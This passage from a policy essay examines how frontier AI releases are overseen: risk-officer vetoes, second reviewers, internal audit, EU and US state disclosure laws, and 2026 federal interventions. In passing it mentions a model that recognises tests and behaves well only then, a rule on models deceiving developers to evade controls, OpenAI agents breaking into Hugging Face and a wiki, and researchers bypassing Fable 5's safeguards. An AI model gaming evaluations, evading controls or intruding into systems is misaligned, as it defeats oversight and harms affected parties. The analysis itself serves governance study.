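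In one study, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns 24–33 percentage points higher than other banks, after adjusting for differences such as size and capital. Where the officer reported to the chief executive, returns were 28–37 points lower. Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no significant difference to returns. These results suggest that an officer's reporting line matters more than their rank.

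The gaps are very large, but only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result. Cautious banks may also have been more likely to choose the direct line to the board, in which case their caution would explain the returns. Aebi and colleagues had no statistical method to rule this out. They also measured losses to shareholders, whereas the main worry about frontier models is harm to outsiders.

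Their figures on risk committees are a warning to companies that set one up and then neglect it. Banks with a board risk committee did worse, but those whose committees met more often did better. Together, the estimates imply that a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before the association became positive, while the average committee met about four times.

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 large American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each group on six measures, including whether it had a risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. During the crisis, groups that had scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had a smaller proportion of bad loans, and their shares fell less on their worst trading days.

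Here too, a cautious culture could have produced both the strong risk officer and the low risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Groups whose shares had the worst trading days in 1998, when Russia's financial crisis spread abroad, had weaker risk functions over the following decade, which suggests that the crisis had not made them much more cautious. Further tests suggested that changes in a group's appetite for risk could not fully explain the association. But neither study measured whether a risk officer could veto anything, so they are better evidence for independence than for a veto.

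A third study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017), is less encouraging. Many banks appointed risk officers around the turn of the century, and the banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives then soared. The researchers argue that the officers encouraged this because they had come to maximise returns for a given level of risk and saw derivatives as a way to do it. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell added that having a risk officer may have led other managers to become less cautious.

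This is compatible with the other two studies, since a risk officer could be useful in a strong and independent position and harmful in a position without real power. JPMorgan Chase was an exception. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* reported that its chief executive, James Dimon, served as his own interim risk officer after the previous one retired, at a time when others in the industry admired the bank's control of risk. A careful chief executive may need less supervision, but a company can't count on always having one.

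### Does the case for a veto hold up?

The argument for letting someone overrule the chief executive depends on four premises:

1. Commercial pressure biases the chief executive towards launching.
2. The person with the veto would be less biased.
3. That person would know enough to judge the launch.
4. That person would use the veto when it was needed.

If all four are true, a veto should prevent some dangerous releases. It could still be a bad idea if it blocked too many safe ones.

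Schuett notes that a pause is so expensive for a developer that the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. One could reply that a bad launch is expensive too, so a chief executive who owns shares should want to avoid one. When Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, the shares of its parent company, Alphabet, lost 9% of their value, or about $100 billion.

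Evidence from banks suggests that owning shares is not enough of a safeguard. Aebi and colleagues cite research by Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found that bank chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and suffered huge losses. They had apparently believed their banks were safe. The first premise therefore requires only that a chief executive sincerely underestimates a risk that would be costly to take seriously, not that they are dishonest or reckless. Investors punished Google for a mistake that everyone could see, but they may care much less about a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm outsiders.

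A safety officer may not be less biased than the chief executive, since the officer also draws a salary from the company and may own shares in it. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence even people who are officially independent of them, and the risk officers in Pernell's study seem to have shared the bankers' enthusiasm for returns. An officer might also be too cautious, as Janet Woodcock thought drug reviewers were.

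An officer with biases can still be a useful veto holder if the officer's pressures differ from the chief executive's, since a launch must then satisfy both. The company can help by not tying the officer's bonus to launches. To limit excessive caution, it can require the officer to name in writing the severe risk behind each veto, and let the board overrule the officer on the record. A board under commercial pressure may overrule too readily, but each director would then share responsibility for the launch.

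The veto holder usually depends on the people who want to launch for information. Schuett and colleagues list ways a company can mislead an ethics board, on purpose or by accident. It can withhold information, deliver it late or hide the important part in a long document. This is a serious objection to giving the veto to outsiders, who have few other sources.

An internal officer who knows less than the launch team can close much of that gap with a testing staff, direct access to the model and a minimum review period that starts only when the evidence is complete, as the FDA's clock does. If the officer can refuse to sign for lack of evidence, the launch team also has a reason to hand it over early. But even with better access, the officer needs an agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable. Without one, the officer and the chief executive could study the same facts and disagree in good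 faith.

The weakest premise is that the officer would use the veto. Evidence of danger is rarely conclusive, but everyone at the company can see how a delay hurts the business. An officer who stops a launch may face angry colleagues, and would have to worry that a rival will release a similar model without incident. Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days. A sensible officer might conclude from this that using the veto would put their own job at risk.

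A power to delay one product would be easier to use than a power to dismiss the chief executive. A fixed term for the officer would also help, as would a two-signature rule, under which an officer with doubts can hold off signing. A veto that nobody uses may still be working, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from one held by a timid officer who approves everything.

The veto could also make people less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. Similarly, a chief executive might feel freer to propose a doubtful launch, trusting the officer to catch any danger, while the officer assumes that the chief executive would not propose anything really dangerous.

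### What a second reviewer adds

To see when a second reviewer is worth having, suppose that each of two reviewers misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones, and that either can veto a release.

Suppose the chief executive and a second person with a veto each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently, both miss a dangerous model in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so adding the veto reduces the share of dangerous models that get through from 20% to 4%. Both approve a safe model in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, so the share of safe models wrongly blocked rises from 10% to 19%.

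Now suppose they judge as one person in half the cases and independently in the other half. They miss 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% of dangerous models and wrongly block 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 19% = 14.5% of safe ones.

| Who reviews | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent reviewers, either can veto | 4% | 19% |
| Two who judge alike in half the cases, either can veto | 12% | 14.5% |
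| Two who always judge alike | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must object to stop a release | 36% | 1% |

The last row applies to a committee that can stop a launch only by a unanimous vote. With two members, it misses dangerous models more often than a single reviewer would, and each extra member raises the miss rate. A company could therefore advertise a large safety committee with a veto, yet make that veto almost useless by requiring unanimity.

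A second reviewer is worth the extra wrong blocks only if dangerous models are common enough. Suppose ten models in 1,000 are dangerous. One reviewer misses two and wrongly blocks 99 safe models. Adding an independent second reviewer stops another 1.6 dangerous models on average but blocks 89 more safe ones, or about 56 for each extra dangerous model caught. If a harmful release costs $20 billion and a wrongly blocked model costs $300 million, those 56 blocks cost about $17 billion, so the second reviewer is barely worthwhile.

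If only five models in 1,000 are dangerous, an internal veto wrongly blocks about 112 safe models for each extra dangerous one it catches. At $300 million per wrong block, that costs about $34 billion, which is too much. In practice, an internal veto often means a few weeks' delay for more tests, so a wrong block may cost far less than $300 million.

When the reviewers judge alike in half the cases, the second one catches half as many extra dangerous models, and blocks half as many extra safe ones, as an independent reviewer would. The company gets less for the second reviewer's salary, but the larger problem is that managers who assume the reviewers are independent will believe that 4% of dangerous models get through, when the true figure is 12%.

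Two reviewers are especially likely to agree if they rely on the same tests. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it would fool both of them, however careful and honest they were, so they could both approve some of the most dangerous models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approve the same Risk Report, so the officer's approval may add little to the chief executive's unless the officer has other evidence.

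A second reviewer is more useful if they use a different method from the first. If the first relies on the company's standard tests, the second could hire outside specialists to attack the safeguards, or study how the model has behaved during internal use. It also helps if the two report to different people, since reviewers who fear the same boss may make the same mistakes.

Adding a second reviewer, even an independent one, doesn't help if each becomes less careful because the other is there. If one careful reviewer working alone would miss 20% of dangerous models, two independent reviewers who each missed 45% would together do no better, since both would miss the same model about 20% of the time. Asking each to write down a judgment before seeing the other's would make it harder for them to rely on each other.

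### What internal audit can check

Someone also has to check whether a veto works in practice. In most large companies this is the job of *internal audit*, a team that reports directly to the board and examines how well the company manages its risks. A risk officer tells the board how dangerous a product is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust those reports. When Schuett was writing, no frontier developer appeared to have such a team.

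Schuett proposes that auditors ask how a developer chooses its safety tests and whether it has left out an important danger. They could also challenge researchers who explain away a worrying result, and check whether the company follows the intent of its safety framework or only its formal requirements. They would do this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. Employees who feared retaliation could report their concerns to the auditors, who could pass them on to the board.

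*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides internal audits into three levels. Auditors can examine the model, for instance by checking whether its safeguards resist attack; the systems around it, including the security of the weights; and governance, including who may approve a release and who may override an objection.

Governance audits are the cheapest. Gomez and colleagues also expect the findings of these audits to stay valid longest, because companies rarely change who decides what. Anthropic fits that assumption poorly because it often rewrites its policy. Governance audits can also miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling security incidents but had not fixed a known flaw that attackers then used.

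Suppose auditors review a developer's last eight launches and find that in five of them, the safety officer received the full test results less than a day before the deadline and still approved the launch. All five approvals may have been correct, but the board would learn that the officer had little chance to refuse. It could then set a minimum review period.

Letting auditors approve releases would undermine their main job, because they would later have to judge whether their own approval was sound. The board would then need someone else to tell it whether the auditors were doing their job. Gomez and colleagues raise a similar concern about auditors who review controls they recently helped design.

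Audits are also too slow to require before every launch. According to Gomez and colleagues, even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, while major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days. Auditors would either delay much of the company's work or begin to skimp on their reviews. They are more useful when they can spend two months examining a question that the launch team had to answer in two days.

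Internal auditors can come under management's influence too, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The company could then restrict its most sensitive material to its own employees while still including outsiders in the most important reviews. The auditors could not stop a launch, but if they found that a chief executive had pressed the safety officer to sign, they could tell the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive.

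## What must developers tell governments, and can notice replace approval?

Governments depend on developers for most of what they know about an unreleased model. The European Union and California already make developers share some of this information, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The UK relies on voluntary cooperation. Under all five systems, a developer can launch a model if the authority doesn't respond, and only the EU's law explicitly lets the authority take a model off the market afterwards.

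| Place | Who receives the information | What the developer provides, and when | Can the recipient stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Notification within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the criteria for systemic risk. A model report by launch. Incident reports within 2–15 days | It has no veto, but it can demand changes and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
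| California | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | A published safety framework. A public report by launch. Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months. Incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York, from 2027 | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a statement about the company | No |
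| Illinois, from 2027 | The public, the state's emergency management agency and, for incidents, the attorney general | As in New York, but the framework only from 2028 | No |
| UK | The AI Security Institute | Whatever access the developer agrees to give, often before launch | No |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has additional rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will. The duty applies once developers know they are developing such a model (European Commission, 2026). A company usually knows how much computing power it has set aside, so the notification can arrive before training is finished.

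At that stage nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised to give the AI Office the details in a *model report*, which describes the model, the company's assessment of severe risks and its reasons for finding them acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, but in some cases the company can submit a shorter version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

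These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

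The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and turns to its formal powers if these fail. Even then, if the developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. This is a reasonable way to treat a company that wants to comply, but the developer doesn't have to postpone a launch during these talks.

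The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not delay enforcement against these models. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office can therefore examine a developer's chatbot together with the model inside it, which makes its recall power more practical. Neither change introduced a waiting period before launch.

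### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which gives legal force to what was once a voluntary promise. The fines also give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are hard to violate.

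The developer publishes its report on a new model on its own website and doesn't have to send it to any official first, so California's government can learn of a launch at the same time as everyone else. Even the CFTC, which has little power over new futures contracts, gets notice of them at least one business day before trading starts.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. A developer must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can share incident reports with the federal government, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

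California's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models apparently injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the law probably required a report only if the deception rule applied, and lawyers could argue that either way.

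New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definitions but is stricter on several points. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, describe their safety practices "in detail", and get the state's agreement to send internal-use summaries on a different schedule. The new office can also add reporting duties by regulation, so it could fill some of the law's gaps without new legislation.

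From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies only the company, its main owners and its contacts, so although the requirement resembles a licence, it gives the state no information about a model's safety on which to base a refusal. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. Over a year, the daily penalty comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

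New York is still hiring staff to read what developers send. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

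Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) combines features of both laws. From January 2027, it requires companies to publish a report by launch, report incidents within 72 hours, and file a disclosure statement that they renew every year. A year later, they must also publish a framework and undergo annual independent audits. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

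### How New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases

New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger bill. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Deployment included most of the developer's own uses of the model, but not development or testing. The attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to stop, and fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

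Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), replaced the text with one modelled on California's. They removed the ban and the court orders, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and limited the definition of "deploy" to making a model available to third parties.

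Hochul had a point. The bill didn't define how much risk was unreasonable, so a developer might have found out only in court. But courts have long applied similar standards to makers of cars and machinery, and a few cases would have clarified this one.

The ban would also have been weaker than it sounds, because each developer would have judged whether it applied to its own model. The developer would have had to send the attorney general its safety protocol before deployment, but not its test results or the launch date, so the attorney general would often have learned of a dangerous release only after it happened. Still, the attorney general's power to seek a court order would have worked much like a power to recall the model. The three states' AI laws now provide only for fines, though an attorney general might try to get such an order under general business law.

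The original bill also defined reportable incidents more broadly. A developer would have had to report stolen weights within 72 hours if the theft gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Losing this broader definition arguably mattered more than losing the ban, since officials can do more about stolen weights before someone uses them.

### Voluntary testing in the UK

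The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models using access that developers grant voluntarily. At a summit the UK hosted in November 2023, several leading companies agreed to government testing. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Access later improved, and in 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch.

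These tests can change a product. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had found weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse and that OpenAI had fixed some of them. The institute could not order those fixes, but it had skilled testers, access to the model itself instead of a summary, and a company willing to listen.

A voluntary arrangement gives the institute less leverage when it disagrees with a developer. The developer can offer three days of testing instead of three weeks, withhold the version it plans to sell, or launch before the results arrive. The institute also has a reason to be tactful in public, since it needs the company's permission to test the next model.

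### The timing of each notice

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU Code plans to launch a new model worldwide on 1 June 2027. It follows the standard three-month schedule for its internal-use summaries.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Which authority hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The company's disclosure statements are due | New York and Illinois learn who owns the company |
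| 11 January | The company settles its training plan and knows the model will pass the EU threshold | The AI Office, by 25 January |
| 31 March | The company summarises the risks from internal use of its older models | California, New York and Illinois |
| 5 April | Staff start using the new model | None |
| 10–28 May | British testers examine the model at the company's invitation | The UK's AI Security Institute |
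| 1 June | The model launches | The AI Office receives a model report, and everyone can read the public report |
| 10 June | The company learns that the model attacked a hospital network without human supervision and that more than 50 patients suffered serious injuries | New York and Illinois by 13 June, California by 25 June, and the AI Office within 2–15 days if the incident falls under EU rules |
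| 30 June | The company sends its first summary that covers internal use of the new model | California, New York and Illinois |

The AI Office has more than four months' notice before the launch, enough to ask for documents, arrange access and start a dialogue. It would have to take the initiative, though, because the notification doesn't cover abilities the model has yet to gain. The British testers know much more about the finished model, but they have only three weeks and can only try to persuade the developer to act on what they find.

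The American states learn nothing useful about this model before it launches. If staff had started using it in early March, and the company had assessed the risk by the end of that month, the states would have received a summary two months before the launch. They couldn't have stopped the release, but New York's office could have passed the summary to another government body with more power.

A limited preview would help outsiders more than any of the state deadlines would. If the company offered the model to selected customers on 4 May, its public report would probably be due that day, because California exempts outside access only when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Everyone else would then have four weeks to study the report before general release. The company could keep the report private for longer by skipping the preview, so the rule rewards the less cautious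 option.

### What notice achieves without a waiting period

When a developer publishes its rules, outsiders can check whether it follows them. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but read it as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods.

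The Midas Project could not have made its case without the framework and the published rating. But the model was already on sale when the argument began, and a company that writes its own rules has an advantage in any dispute about what they mean.

Notice also creates a record. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that removes sensitive passages from a published document must explain why and keep the full version for five years. The New York and Illinois laws don't let injured people sue over a violation, but someone suing for negligence could still use the documents to show what the company knew. A manager who expects a court to read the risk assessment has good reason to take it seriously before launch.

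Defenders can use notice to prepare if it comes early enough. A bank that learns in April that a model due for release in June will be good at breaking into its type of software has time to look for flaws and fix them before attackers get the model. Anthropic's limited preview of Claude Mythos Preview gave some defenders such a head start, but no state's notice law would have required it.

Confidential notice helps defenders less than public notice does. When OpenAI's agents seized a page on a German wiki, the company may or may not have told California, which keeps such reports out of public records. Secrecy makes sense while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but it also keeps other developers from learning quickly from the mistake.

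The penalties also limit what notice can achieve. An American fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million. A developer in a close race might accept the American fine to launch on time.

### Does notice suffice?

The most developed argument for starting with disclosure comes from *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should apply SB 53, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to know which rules will work, so acting early may lock in a bad policy, while waiting may allow people to be hurt. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and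 governments check whether the companies' claims are true.

Disclosure could also prepare governments for an approval regime, because officials who have read several years of risk assessments and incident reports should become better at recognising a dangerous model. Disclosure also takes little work. A developer that already publishes a system card can satisfy California's reporting rule by including the necessary information in it.

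Supporters of notice can also argue that a regulator with little power to block a product can still persuade companies to take precautions. The CFTC had few ways to block bitcoin futures, but it persuaded the exchanges to demand high deposits from traders. The AI Office might influence developers in the same way.

The argument against relying on notice is that it may not protect people who never use the model but could still be harmed by it. If a stranger uses a new model to attack a hospital, a report published at launch helps the patients only if someone else can act on it in time.

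Learning from incidents is also slow. California's first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, and all three will combine and anonymise the reports. At the current pace of releases, a company could launch three more major models before the public could learn from a single incident. If the first serious incident is a catastrophe, the evidence will come too late to help its victims.

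Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that SB 53 should not be the "final chapter" and that California needs better ways to assess models and enough information about serious incidents. One of them has joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

The record of compliance is too short to settle whether notice can replace approval. The European Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it, but it is reporting on a process it runs, and it has had enforcement powers for only four months. In California, the best-known public dispute was about an ambiguous sentence. Neither case shows whether notice has prevented a dangerous launch.

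For a model on the developer's own servers, notice can achieve much of what approval would if it reaches an authority early and the authority can have the model withdrawn. The EU comes reasonably close to meeting both conditions, although its early notification contains little about the model's dangers. The states neither require early notice of a launch nor have a power to reverse it. Notice alone is a poor substitute for approval when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because even the EU's recall power would come too late.

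The states could improve their laws without creating a veto. If developers had to send the launch report to officials confidentially two weeks before release, officials could warn the operators of vulnerable systems, ask the developer questions or alert the federal government. They could not complete a full review in two weeks, but they could notice that a company had left out an important test. Developers would lose some flexibility over launch dates and would have to trust the state to keep their plans secret.

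## How did the United States government come to influence releases in 2026?

No American law lets the federal government approve or reject a frontier model before its release. Yet in June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for 19 days, and White House officials persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 from the public for about two weeks. The government relied on voluntary agreements, export-control law and requests that companies had good reasons not to refuse.

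### Testing agreements and a cancelled ceremony

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a Commerce Department office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their major models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models (Tillipman, *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, 2026). Much like the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI could advise a developer but had no power to stop a launch. The original agreements didn't require anyone to publish the results (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

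By then the White House was already trying to influence who could use a model. In late April it opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Claude Mythos Preview access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them.

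In May the White House drafted an executive order that asked developers for 90 days' access to their most capable models. It invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing, then cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly because of phone calls from David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. The loudest public objection was that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. Tillipman thinks the narrower worry that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system was more important.

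Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the review from 90 days to 30. That was a large concession, because a 90-day review could have taken up most of the time between two major releases.

### Executive Order 14409

The Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to set up a process with three parts:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director must consult several other officials but doesn't need their agreement.
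2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer gives officials a model on 1 March, opens it to selected banks and hospitals on 31 March, and releases it to the public on 21 April. The government then has 30 days before any outside customer uses the model, and another three weeks before the public can. The order doesn't specify the timing for a developer that skips the preview.

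The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model. The NSA director can apparently designate a model even if its developer has not asked for a decision, but the designation by itself doesn't stop a launch.

The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The order also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer that disagrees with a designation has no remedy under the order.

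Although the order gave the main decision to the NSA, CAISI continued its tests. But about a week after the signing, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. Outsiders therefore lost a source of information just as government testing became more important.

OpenAI quickly promised to take part, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Tillipman suggests that government contracts were one reason. The large developers all sell to federal agencies and want to sell more, and even without a licensing law, an agency can favour suppliers that join the review. She cites FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services, which began as guidance to agencies and became, in practice, a requirement for selling to them. A presidential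 memorandum issued three days after the order also told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with the memorandum's AI policies.

Developers had also seen what could happen to a company that defied the government. In February, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered companies that work with the military to remove Anthropic's software from that work, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

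### The letter that shut down Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a compulsory legal power. It sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States without a government licence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

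Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed an *is-informed letter*, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, without publishing a general rule. The department often uses these letters to restrict sales of computer chips to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but it had never sent one this broad.

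*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 export-control act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence if a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

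The department stretched these powers in at least three ways. It had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to the model's weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. Finally, the rule on military intelligence concerns specific countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

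The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. According to Anthropic, officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If so, the shutdown denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may have wanted to act before anyone knew how much the method could do. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, but it still supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe models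 through a transparent process.

The government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Those tests gave Anthropic no protection against a later shutdown, whereas CFTC approval gives a futures exchange at least some. If voluntary testing does not help protect a release from a shutdown, developers have less reason to agree to it.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

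Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and report serious bypasses quickly. DW reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to address security risks proactively and cooperate with the government. Although the order described early access as voluntary, it had become part of a settlement for Anthropic.

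### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, a family of models led by Sol. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the models first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also spoke to Altman to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

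Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI argued in its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", partly because it kept useful tools from people who defend computer systems.

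The White House cleared a wider launch after more testing and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Altman's public statements are good evidence that the request changed what OpenAI did. He called the preview "bad news" and wrote that it had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

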